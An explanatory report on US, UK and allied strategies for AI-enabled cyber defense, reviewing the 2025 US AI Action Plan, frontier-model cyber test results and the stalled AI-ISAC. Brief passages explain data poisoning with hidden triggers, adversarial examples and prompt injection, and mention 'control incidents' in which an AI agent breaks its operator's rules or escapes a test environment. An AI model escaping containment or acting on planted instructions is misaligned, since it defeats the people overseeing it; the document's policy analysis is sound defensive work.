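# National strategies for AI-enabled cyber defense: the 2025 US AI Action Plan and allied plans

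## What is AI-enabled cyber defense, and why do governments plan for it?

AI-enabled cyber defense is the use of artificial intelligence to protect computer systems from attack. *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), divides it into three kinds of work: hardening systems before an attack, detecting and investigating intrusions, and automating the response. Much of the recent interest comes from frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, because they can read a program's code, find weaknesses and write fixes.

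Attackers can use the same skill, which is the main reason governments have begun to plan. The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended a short list of defensive measures. During 2026, as models became able to find and exploit software flaws on their own, the US, the UK and other allies added orders, programs and strategies. These governments are most concerned about critical infrastructure, the systems whose failure would seriously harm a country, such as power, water, hospitals, banking and telecommunications.

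### One vulnerability, from discovery to attack

A vulnerability is a flaw in software, hardware or configuration that an attacker can use. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that in early 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, a frontier model from the US company, found a 27-year-old vulnerability in OpenBSD. This operating system is known for strong security and runs firewalls and other critical infrastructure. The vulnerability let anyone who could connect to a machine running OpenBSD crash it remotely.

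Many software vulnerabilities used to go unnoticed because few people had the expertise to find them. AI makes the search easier for everyone. The AI model Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old vulnerability in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without catching it. Developers can use such a model to find and fix flaws in old code, but attackers can use it to find zero-days, which are vulnerabilities that the software's developers do not yet know about. *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*, from New Zealand's NCSC, makes the same point.

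A well-meaning finder then reports the vulnerability privately to whoever maintains the software, while an attacker saves time by skipping this step. Anthropic reported the OpenBSD vulnerability this way. AI can help by reproducing the fault and ranking its severity, but it also increases the number of reports that people have to read. For vulnerabilities still without a fix, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that lets it later prove what it knew and when.

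Next the maintainers write a patch, a software change that removes the vulnerability. AI speeds this up as well. In remarks prepared for November 3, 2026, NCSC chief executive Richard Horne said that large technology providers were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update. He said the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of the system that runs most servers, had patched more than a thousand in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). But once a patch is published, anyone can compare the new code with the old to see where the weakness was, and a model that reads code well makes the comparison quick.

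A patch protects a machine only once it is installed. A phone may install one overnight, but staff in a hospital or power station may have to test it against old equipment and wait for a planned shutdown. AI can list the affected machines and suggest which to patch first, but it does little to shorten the wait for a shutdown. In May 2026, Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told organizations to prepare for a "patch wave", a surge of urgent updates (The Record, *British cyber agency warns of looming 'patch wave'*).

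Until an operator installs a patch, an attacker can build an exploit, a method or program that uses the vulnerability to break in or cause damage. This also used to require a specialist, but Mythos Preview combined several vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, without human guidance, to get from an ordinary user's account to complete control of the machine. Criminals do not need exploits this sophisticated. On November 24, 2026, the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, none of which involved new weaknesses. Cheap open models and ready-made attack software had lowered the attackers' costs (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Finding vulnerabilities and producing patches faster therefore helps operators only to the extent that they can keep up with installing the patches.

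### Why infrastructure operators fall behind, and who steps in

Many operators of critical infrastructure cannot keep up with security patches. Private companies own much of this infrastructure in the US and the UK, and small towns run many American water systems on small budgets. The equipment often stays in service for decades, sometimes after its maker has stopped issuing patches, and shutting it down for an update can interrupt the service. Operational technology, the computers that control physical machinery, is especially hard to keep updated.

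Money spent on security also competes with spending whose benefits are easier to see. Whitehouse blames the backlog of unfixed technical problems on organizations that put short-term gains ahead of resilient products, according to iTnews' *UK cyber security agency warns of AI-driven 'patch wave'*. The UK's NCSC calls the result "tech on the cheap" in *Cyber chief* (2026), and expects AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years. In the US, Geller's *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could* (2026) treats the vulnerabilities AI found in internet-connected devices as a sign of continuing weakness in critical infrastructure. Where patching is slow, New Zealand's NCSC tells organizations to assume that somebody will break in, and to take old systems and operational technology off the internet where they can.

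When an electricity company skimps on security, its customers bear part of the harm from any blackout that results, which gives governments a reason to intervene. Governments also have classified intelligence, which companies lack, about who is attacking and how. Jarvis (2026), in *Security Minister's speech to CYBERUK 2026*, told British businesses that the government could set standards, share intelligence and give support, but could not make their decisions for them. He also said that the NCSC had handled more than 200 nationally significant incidents in the previous year, over twice as many as the year before.

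Five public bodies do most of this work in the two countries with the largest plans:

- The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, oversees the protection of federal systems and critical infrastructure from hackers, as Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* describes.
- The US National Security Agency (NSA) gathers intelligence from foreign communications and helps secure the government's most sensitive military and intelligence systems.
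- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the US Commerce Department, evaluates AI models, and in July 2026 published a joint assessment with AISI of the cyber abilities of the Chinese model Kimi K3.
- The NCSC, part of the UK intelligence agency GCHQ, advises British organizations on security and helps them through serious incidents.
- AISI, which the UK government set up in 2023 and which sits in its science and technology department, tests frontier models for dangerous abilities.

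### How Mythos Preview changed official thinking

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access to a group of large technology and finance companies and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software, rather than releasing the model to the public.

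On the same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell summoned the heads of the largest US banks to the Treasury to discuss the risk, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reports that Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, confirmed the meeting on television. Two weeks later Jarvis said the UK would need to build AI-powered cyber defenses on a national scale and could not protect its most important networks just by buying commercial products. In June the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would transform both attack and defense within months.

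AISI's own tests are the best early evidence of whether the alarm was justified, because they do not rely on the company's claims. AISI used "The Last Ones", a cyber range (a simulated network on which a model can practice an attack) that copies a small, weakly defended company network. A full takeover requires 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and no earlier model had completed it. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* notes that the range had no active defenders and did not penalize the model for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system.

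Some skeptics thought Anthropic had exaggerated. Epoch AI, a research group that reviewed the public evidence, reports one of their arguments: OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on various cyber benchmarks, and its launch led to no catastrophe. This is a fair argument against Mythos Preview being uniquely dangerous, but it also means that two companies had reached the same level within weeks, which is less comforting. In further tests in May, AISI found that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and completed a second range that the earlier version had failed to complete.

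### What AI can do in late 2026

By December, AISI had partly answered the question it left open in April. It spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. The range simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. The network follows many of the practices that security specialists recommend, and AISI did not plant a way in. Each model started with a connection to the network but no valid login. AISI gave it no help beyond stating the goal, which was to gain administrative control of the research systems.

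AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved the Zero Energy cyber range in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) counts 12 successful runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 for GPT-6 Astra. The median run for GPT-6.2 Astra lasted 15.4 hours and cost $168, and the quickest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote that he and his colleagues had expected the range to remain unsolved for much longer.

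The conditions favored the attacker in several ways, which Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*, sets out:

- AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work.
- The network ran automated protection software, but no person or AI system was there to notice the intrusion and respond.
- One of the standard Windows protections was off for technical reasons.
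- A wrongly configured router let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones.

The lack of defenders is the most serious objection, because in a real company somebody might have cut the intruder off during those 15 hours. The router seems a weaker objection, because specialists spent months on this network and still made a mistake, and the average hospital network surely contains more. Zero Energy was also small and had none of the old systems that real organizations accumulate.

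A second tester, the security company Irregular, sets models to work on real software and hardware. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the success rate on hard challenges rose from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% for GPT-6 Astra, but neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite". OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cyber ability, and AISI considers that its results support the rating. A model meets OpenAI's definition of "Critical" if it can find and exploit zero-days in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

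The NCSC responded on the day of AISI's announcement with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which urged organizations to reassess their resilience. Abilities like these soon spread beyond a few companies. AISI found earlier in 2026 that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months before them. The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI warned that this did not predict whether open models would match the jump that came with Mythos Preview.

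### The offense-defense balance and tilting

The offense-defense balance is how easy or expensive it is to attack computer systems compared with defending them. A technology can make attackers and defenders much faster without changing the balance. It can also shift the balance unintentionally if one side is better placed to use it.

Officials and researchers disagree about which side AI favors. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argues in a post that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can (reported in Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). A criminal loses little if an AI agent crashes a server, but a hospital whose own agent does the same may harm a patient. Anthropic is more hopeful about the long run, because the models that find vulnerabilities in old software can also help write new software with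 fewer of them. A commentary from RUSI, a British defense think tank, expects a dangerous period followed by a new contest, in which both sides have similar tools and the advantage goes to whoever is better at the things AI cannot yet do.

Tilting means acting deliberately to make a technology help defenders more than attackers. Anthropic tried to do this by giving Mythos Preview to the maintainers of critical software and withholding it from everyone else. Releasing a powerful vulnerability-finding tool to the public would not count as tilting, even if it did a lot of good, because attackers could use it too.

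### Three yardsticks

Government plans mix firm commitments with hopes, often in the same paragraph, so it helps to judge each measure on three separate counts.

A measure is concrete if it has a named lead, a deliverable, a date and an observable sign of completion. Jarvis's April 2026 call for national AI-powered defenses had none of these when he made it. He said the government would set out its formal agenda "in due course". A vague measure can become concrete later, so the date of the judgment matters.

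To judge a plan's funding, readers need to know the amount, the period it covers and whether the money is new or redirected. In the same speech, Jarvis announced £90 million for cyber resilience and called it new, but he did not give the period, so it is unclear whether this is a large annual program or a small one spread over many years.

A measure counts as direct tilting if its purpose is to help defenders more than attackers. Giving infrastructure operators early access to a model that attackers cannot get would qualify, but general support for AI research would not, even if some of the results later proved useful for defense. Because the definition considers only a measure's purpose, a measure can qualify and still fail, for instance because operators receive the tools but have nobody to install the patches.

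## What does the 2025 US AI Action Plan say about cyber defense?

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on July 23, 2025. The plan covers subjects from power lines to job training. Its cyber defense material fills less than two pages and recommends eight actions under three headings: critical infrastructure, secure-by-design AI and incident response. The plan encourages infrastructure operators to defend themselves with AI, but the eight actions are mostly about protecting AI systems from attack.

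### Legal status

The plan is a policy document, not a law. President Trump ordered it in January 2025 and gave his advisers 180 days. Its authors were Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy; David Sacks, the president's adviser on AI and crypto; and Marco Rubio, secretary of state and national security adviser. *Trump’s Plan for AI*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes the key proposals as "just that — proposals", limited to the tools that federal agencies have. They do not bind hospitals or power companies. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in a database of AI policies, labels the plan "enacted", but this can only mean that the White House adopted it.

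Trump signed three executive orders, which bind federal agencies, on the day the plan came out, but none was about cyber defense. They dealt with permits for data centers, exports of American AI, and political bias in the models that the government buys. Jenny Marron of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) asked at the time whether the security recommendations would get orders too. She pointed out that agencies were losing money and staff and would have to make trade-offs.

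Kratsios's office oversees the plan's implementation, according to the House Science Committee's *Advancing America’s AI Action Plan* (2026), a briefing for a hearing at which he testified.

### Defending with AI, and defending AI

In its passage on critical infrastructure, the 2025 US AI Action Plan predicts that as AI gets better at writing software, it will become more useful for both attack and defense. That prediction has held up well. The plan adds that many infrastructure owners have little money, but they can "stay ahead of emerging threats" by adopting defensive AI tools.

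An operator that relies on AI also gives attackers a new target. The AI Action Plan therefore calls for AI in "safety-critical or homeland security applications" to be secure by design, which means that its makers build in protection from the start. It also calls for these systems to detect changes in their own performance and raise an alert when somebody seems to be tampering with them.

A water company could face both tasks. It might use one AI model to watch its network for intruders, while also having to defend a second model that decides how much chlorine to add to the water.

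The plan's passage on critical infrastructure names two kinds of attack on AI systems without explaining them. One is data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the data a model learns from. For example, if a power company trains a model to recognize unusual activity on its network, an intruder already inside could slowly increase suspicious traffic over several months so that the model learns to treat it as normal. A more careful attacker might plant a trigger, so that the model misbehaves only when a particular pattern appears.

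An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered to fool a trained model. For instance, adding meaningless bytes to a malicious program can cause an AI scanner to classify it as harmless, even though the program still works as before.

A developer has to control where the training data comes from to guard against poisoning, and test the model on deliberately altered inputs to guard against adversarial examples. Watching for changes in performance, as the plan suggests, will catch clumsy attacks, but a model with a hidden trigger may perform normally until the attacker activates the trigger.

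The plan's cybersecurity sections do not mention prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that a language model will read. CyberScoop's *Trump AI plan pushes critical infrastructure to use AI for cyber defense* (2025) lists it among the main weaknesses of language models. It is an obvious danger for AI agents because they act on the outside material they read.

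### The eight actions

In the table, DHS is the Department of Homeland Security, which includes CISA. NIST is the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department agency that includes CAISI. ODNI is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies. The plan does not define completion for any of the actions, so the last column lists evidence of completion that an outsider could reasonably look for.

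| Action | Lead body | Verb used | Deadline | Money | Sign of completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-ISAC for critical infrastructure | DHS, with CAISI and the Office of the National Cyber Director | "Establish" | None | None | A working center that sends out warnings |
| Guidance for companies on AI-specific vulnerabilities and threats | DHS | "Issue and maintain" | None | None | Published guidance, kept up to date |
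| Sharing of known AI vulnerabilities with companies | None named | "Ensure" | None | None | Federal warnings about flaws in AI systems |
| Responsible AI and generative AI frameworks and toolkits | Defense Department, with NIST and ODNI | "Continue to refine" | None | None | Unclear; any revision would count |
| Intelligence-community standard on AI assurance | ODNI, consulting the Defense Department and CAISI | "Publish" | None | None | A published standard |
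| Standards, best practices and kits for incident response | NIST, including CAISI | "Partner" with industry | None | None | Standards and kits that cover AI |
| Changes to CISA's response playbooks | None named | "Modify" | None | None | A new edition |
| Sharing of AI vulnerability information under Executive Order 14306 | Defense Department, DHS and ODNI | "Encourage" | None in the plan; November 1, 2025 in the order | None | Unclear |

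Since the plan sets no dates, none of the eight is concrete in the sense used here. The intelligence-community standard on AI assurance comes closest, because it has a lead body and a recognizable deliverable. AI assurance means gathering evidence that an AI system is reliable and hard to manipulate. Actions worded as "encourage" or "continue to refine" are much weaker, since an agency could claim to be doing either at any time.

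The one date in the table comes from Executive Order 14306, the White House's *Sustaining Select Efforts To Strengthen the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2025), which Trump signed about seven weeks before the plan came out. The order required the Defense Department, DHS and ODNI to include flaws in AI software in their normal procedures for handling vulnerabilities. It also required them to share indicators of compromise for AI systems, which are signs of a possible break-in, such as a suspicious file or network address. The plan adds very little to this, since it only asks the same three bodies to "encourage" responsible sharing as part of that work.

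The order also supported defensive uses of AI by requiring agencies to open their existing datasets for cyber defense research to academics by the same date, as far as business confidentiality and national security allowed. The plan's cyber sections do not address this requirement. GovWin IQ's *Trump’s Cybersecurity Order Adjusts Requirements for Software, AI and Other Technologies* (2025) notes that the order also dropped a public-private partnership on using AI that President Biden had launched in January.

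All eight of the plan's actions are at least partly about protecting AI systems or preparing for their failure. Two may also help against attackers who use AI. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, interpreted the DHS guidance as including advice on countering such attackers, and later said it expected the AI-ISAC to help warn companies about autonomous malware. But none of the actions would give a water company a defensive AI tool or pay for somebody to run it. The plan's general measures to speed up AI adoption, such as centers where companies can test new tools, might help indirectly, but they do not mention cyber defense.

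### Data centers and model testing

The AI Action Plan also says that the government is expected to use AI with some of its most sensitive data, and that the data centers involved should withstand "the most determined and capable nation-state actors". It recommends new technical standards for these data centers and wider use of classified computing. The Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, the National Security Council and NIST would lead this work. Bill Anderson-Samways of IAPS argued that contractors should have to use such sites for training models as well as running them, since a hostile state could interfere at either stage.

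Agencies have made some progress. NIST has issued a first draft of SP 800-239, which analyzes threats to AI data centers and gives basic recommendations. The Wilson Center, a Washington think tank, counts this draft as a partial result in its audit, *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026). The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, has opened its first cloud system for secret nuclear data. In a memorandum, NSPM-11, the president has also told agencies to draw up a roadmap for high-security computing.

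The plan tasks CAISI with testing frontier models for national security risks, including cyberattacks, in partnership with the companies that build them. CAISI should also look for backdoors and other malicious behavior in foreign AI systems that American infrastructure operators might use. According to the plan, the dangers of American models are a preview of what adversaries will have later, because the US leads in AI. AISI's estimate that open-weight models trail closed ones by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks gives this some support, but it also suggests that the US will have only a short warning.

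This is the plan's best measure against attackers who use AI, and agencies have acted on it. CAISI has published evaluations of the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 and, jointly with AISI, an assessment of Kimi K3. But the Wilson Center found no public evidence of how agencies use the results, for instance when they buy software or advise infrastructure operators.

The section on innovation adds two smaller measures to protect AI systems. One is a research program under the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), partly on making models harder to fool. The other is a hackathon at which academics would search AI systems for security flaws.

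### Reactions in July and August 2025

Security specialists mostly liked the plan's cyber provisions. Joe O'Brien of IAPS welcomed the AI-ISAC and the DHS guidance as parts of a "nervous system" that would alert the government to AI threats. His colleague Christopher Covino welcomed the government's early attention to security because software companies had spent years putting features first, which left widespread vulnerabilities. The R Street Institute's *Cyber and National Security Implications of America's AI Action Plan* (2025) praised the plan for making cybersecurity a foundation of AI progress, but warned that carrying out the plan would be the hard part.

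The plan's cyber headings only encourage infrastructure operators in general terms to adopt defensive tools, and none of the eight actions builds on that encouragement. Some admirers have credited the plan with more than this. Tews (2025), in *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI*, wrote that it recommends that operators use AI to reduce their vulnerabilities, manage complex systems and respond quickly to attacks.

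When the plan was published, CyberScoop pointed out that it proposed no new spending and did not explain how utilities with little money would buy and maintain AI defenses. The plan also did not define "safety-critical" or "homeland security applications", so operators could not tell whether the advice on secure design applied to them. CyberScoop added that AI tools still needed a lot of expert supervision. That objection is weaker now that models can work unaided for hours, but a utility still needs somebody to test and install the patches.

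Daniel Bardenstein, a former CISA official, asked why a plan with pillars for innovation, infrastructure and diplomacy had none for security and trust. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, approved of the plan's attention to AI security but thought the plan as a whole promoted AI and largely neglected its harms.

There was also an older disagreement about whether voluntary promises work. Under Biden, CISA ran a secure-by-design campaign in which technology companies signed up to shared principles. Supporters said it brought the industry together, while skeptics said nobody could enforce the promises. CyberScoop suggested that the Trump administration's dislike of regulation could undermine its own efforts to make AI more secure. The skeptics have a point, since a company faces no penalty for ignoring a recommendation, and its customers may not find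 out until something goes wrong.

Covino argued that the incident response measures would improve the procedures of separate agencies but leave a gap, because a serious AI incident could hit several industries at once. He proposed a federal coordination group for such cases, modeled on the existing one for major cyberattacks.

Cybersecurity Dive doubted that the agencies had enough staff. NIST was losing AI and cyber researchers, which had already hurt CAISI, and layoffs at CISA could make it harder for that agency to take on a project like an AI-ISAC. Shaun Ee and O'Brien of IAPS noted that the plan mentions CAISI 17 times, although no law guaranteed the center's existence.

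### What agencies had delivered by late 2026

According to the Wilson Center's audit, agencies had completed 7 of the plan's 103 recommendations and partly carried out 54 by August 27, 2026. Work on 9 more was in progress, and the auditors could not verify the other 33 from public evidence. They found that agencies had the best record on recommendations they could satisfy by issuing a document.

That should have favored the cyber actions, since most of them call for documents. Yet the audit's written account does not single out any of the eight. GovCIO Media's *One Year Later* (2026), which lists the most significant programs of the plan's first year, does not include any of them either. The House committee's January 2026 briefing reports follow-up in areas including research computing and education, but not on the cyber headings. Agencies may still have done more than these accounts suggest,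 because new procedures attract less attention than new programs.

The clearest result is on incident response. In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which uses "super intelligence" to mean AI. It sets out ten voluntary practices, including preparing staff, monitoring AI agents, shutting down unwanted activity and notifying the government. It also recommends checking that an agent is securely contained before letting it resume work.

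These practices are mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable AI agents. They deal with "control incidents", in which an agent breaks its operator's rules without instructions from anyone, including an attacker. They are therefore more useful to an AI company whose agent escapes from a test environment than to a hospital whose diagnostic model an outsider has poisoned. The plan also asked for fly-away kits, the portable equipment that response teams take to a victim's site, and written practices cannot supply those.

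CISA's *Cybersecurity Incident & Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2021) set out how federal civilian agencies should respond to break-ins and vulnerabilities. The plan recommended adding material on AI systems and requiring each agency's chief information security officer to consult its chief AI officer, its privacy officials and CAISI. The November 2021 edition still seems to be current. A revised edition would help private infrastructure operators only as a model, because the playbooks are for the government's own systems.

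The intelligence-community standard on AI assurance does not seem to have appeared either. It was meant to come under ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a directive from the last days of the Biden administration. ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives* lists no standard under ICD 505, although its entry for another directive names one. This is weak evidence, because ODNI has archived the page and no longer updates it.

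Progress on the Defense Department's frameworks is harder to judge, because the plan's instruction to "continue to refine" them has no end point. The department has expanded its use of AI. GovCIO Media reports that the department's GenAI.mil platform, launched in December 2025, had more than 1.5 million users by June 2026. Wider use makes good security frameworks more necessary, but it does not show that anyone has improved them.

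Two of the actions concern sharing information about AI vulnerabilities, for which a voluntary channel already existed. In January 2025, CISA (2025) published a guide to sharing information on AI incidents and vulnerabilities through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, its partnership with companies and foreign governments. Executive Order 14306 set a November 2025 deadline for agencies, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether they met it, because the work is internal and the order does not require a public report on it.

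The main new channel is a clearinghouse, called for by a further White House order in June 2026, that would coordinate the search for vulnerabilities in software generally, not just AI systems, and the distribution of patches. Whitford and Dress (2026), in *One year in, US security response tests AI Action Plan*, called the plan's emphasis on national security prescient but wrote that the White House had "veered" from the plan in its handling of vulnerabilities.

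DHS leads or shares the lead on three of the eight actions, but its cyber agency, CISA, has not always had a central role since. In October, Geller (2026) reported in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA was absent from the government's latest AI security project. CISA has still continued to issue guidance. On November 30, 2026, it published *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (CISA, 2026), about ready-made software that uses AI agents to automate parts of an attack. CISA had responded to numerous incidents involving such software at federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure organizations.

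The guidance fits the plan's request for advice on AI threats, but its recommendations are conventional: taking systems off the internet where possible, installing the most urgent patches first, using phishing-resistant logins and giving each account only the access it needs. CISA explains that the software lets attackers work faster and reach more targets, but does not change their techniques or the vulnerabilities they look for. A water company would therefore gain little protection against these attacks by securing its AI models from tampering, which is the plan's main concern.

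## What became of the AI-ISAC and the threat sharing around it?

The first of the plan's eight cyber actions was to set up an AI-ISAC, an information sharing and analysis center for threats to AI systems. More than 16 months later, the center does not seem to exist. DHS had closed the council through which infrastructure companies talked to the government, four months before the plan came out. Since then, Congress has twice let the main law on threat sharing lapse, and the center that serves state and local governments has lost its federal funding.

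### How an ISAC works

An ISAC is a hub through which organizations warn each other about cyber threats. Most ISACs serve a single sector, such as water, finance or healthcare, and their members are the companies and public bodies that run its infrastructure. If somebody breaks into a hospital's network, for example, the warning might travel like this:

1. The hospital's security staff record the technical traces of the attack, known as indicators. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) gives a malicious website and a newly identified technique as examples.
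2. They delete personal data, such as patients' names. US law requires this of companies that want legal protection for sharing.
3. They send the report to the healthcare ISAC, whose analysts compare it with reports from other hospitals. The ISAC can also remove the hospital's name, so that other members learn about the attack but not about the victim.
4. The ISAC warns its members, who can block the website and search their own networks for the same traces.
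5. The ISAC may also pass the indicators to the government, which can alert other sectors and send back what its own agencies know.

Some threat sharing is automated. In DHS's Automated Indicator Sharing program, a central server sends threat indicators straight to participants' security equipment. Most indicators come from government agencies, and companies voluntarily add others.

Removing a victim's name does not always hide its identity. If only one power company in a region uses a certain control system, its competitors may recognize the company from the technical details alone.

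Companies also have legal and commercial reasons to keep quiet about weaknesses. Before Congress passed a law on threat sharing in 2015, a company that reported a weakness risked revealing business secrets to competitors, an antitrust investigation or a shareholder lawsuit, according to CNAS's *America's AI Cyber Defense Gap Needs Congress to Act* (2026), a commentary from a Washington think tank. The reporting company bears these risks, while most of the benefit goes to others.

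CNAS gives an early example of a failure to share threat information. In May 2000, a sharing group for financial companies learned of the ILOVEYOU virus hours before the government did, but did not alert the relevant agencies directly. The virus later reached an estimated 10% of the world's internet-connected devices.

### An ISAC for a technology

The AI-ISAC would be the first ISAC for a technology rather than a sector, as Cybersecurity Dive reported in February 2026. A hospital, a bank and a water company have little equipment in common, but all three may use products built on the same AI model. If an attacker found a way to manipulate that model through the hospital's software, a warning sent only to other hospitals would not reach the bank or the water company.

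The center's membership is less clear. The AI Action Plan describes a center for sharing threat information across critical infrastructure sectors, which suggests that operators would be members. Cybersecurity Dive expected the center to help AI companies exchange information and brief the government, which could then alert operators. A water company would be a member under the first design but might only receive warnings through the government under the second.

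A center for AI companies would also find it harder to keep its members anonymous. There are thousands of hospitals, but only a handful of companies build frontier models, so a description of an attack on one of them would often identify it. Personal data could also be a problem, because an AI company's evidence of misuse may be a customer's conversation with the model, which is harder to strip of personal details than a list of suspicious web addresses.

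### From recommendation to "pre-decisional memo"

The July 2025 plan put DHS in charge of the AI-ISAC but set no deadline. On February 3, 2026, Nick Andersen, CISA's executive assistant director for cybersecurity, gave an update at a technology industry conference. According to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*, he told reporters that the center was still "a pre-decisional memo", meaning a draft the government had not yet decided on. He said officials were considering "a couple of different options" and that he did not know of any timeline.

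Andersen said the government did not want to set up something too similar to what private companies might already have. He also wanted to get the design right so that the AI industry would not later feel it had to create "a separate, parallel group".

No official seems to have reported any progress since. The center still has no launch date, and as of early December 2026 there is no public sign that DHS has opened or canceled it. In August, *The Invisible Backbone*, a report from the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation, still listed information sharing among the things the AI sector lacked. The memo may be stuck, or officials may have quietly dropped it, but outsiders cannot tell which.

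Newer projects have taken over parts of the AI-ISAC's job. In July the White House announced a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services share information about vulnerabilities that advanced AI finds, according to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). The group became the Gold Eagle clearinghouse, which covers more than flaws in AI systems.

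In October, President Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Geller reports that it will coordinate the government's dealings with infrastructure organizations, AI companies and civil society groups. The task force has set up three subcommittees, which cover work with private infrastructure operators, incident reporting and response, and law enforcement. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), which relies on Reuters, describes a meeting on November 12. Members discussed how to encourage operators in banking, energy and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks without worrying about legal consequences. They also discussed national standards for how AI developers share cybersecurity information.

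The AI-ISAC would have faced much the same problems, and the task force has not announced any new rule or legal protection. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, reported that experts thought CISA's absence from the group could make it harder to work with infrastructure operators.

### CIPAC and its replacement

Some information is too sensitive or too tentative to circulate as a written warning. A group of pipeline companies, for example, may want to tell officials which of their systems worry them most and hear what the officials think. For almost two decades they could do this through the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), which DHS created in 2006.

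Federal law normally requires advisory groups to hold open meetings and keep public records. CIPAC was exempt, so companies could discuss weaknesses with officials, and with each other, without automatically making the discussion public. DHS closed it in March 2025. *Cyber information sharing must be fixed* (2026), from FDD, another Washington think tank, describes the closure as part of a general purge of Biden-era advisory councils, although CIPAC was created long before Biden took office.

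Because of the closure, oil and gas leaders no longer knew what they could safely share, so they refused to give the government the findings of a cyber working group and canceled a spring meeting. The evidence that conversations in general became less frank comes mostly from industry representatives and former officials. Industry has an interest in getting its protections back, but the oil and gas case suggests that its concern was not just a bargaining position.

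DHS took more than a year to replace CIPAC. In July 2026, it introduced the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure, or ANCHOR-CI. Andersen had said in February that CIPAC's charter never explicitly covered cybersecurity. He expected the new framework to allow working groups on topics such as undersea cables or operational technology, and to include operators that had no clear place in the old one.

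CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* quotes two former officials on the result. Matt Hayden, a former assistant secretary at DHS, said that CISA can now quickly call meetings about new threats, and that its director can add individual companies to existing infrastructure sectors. An AI developer might be added this way. Bob Kolasky, a former head of CISA's National Risk Management Center, thought it was still unclear whether ANCHOR-CI would improve on what it replaced.

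Critics' main complaint is that the new charter omits the legal protection companies valued most in CIPAC. Errol Weiss, chief security officer of Health-ISAC, said the government must address the legal risks that stop companies from discussing sensitive incidents, according to his organization's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*.

Accounts differ on what companies have lost. Health-ISAC describes CIPAC's protection as a shield from liability, while FDD describes an exemption from open-meeting and public-records rules that also eased fears about antitrust. Confidentiality does not by itself prevent lawsuits, so DHS could restore it and still leave companies worried about being sued.

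### The 2015 information-sharing law

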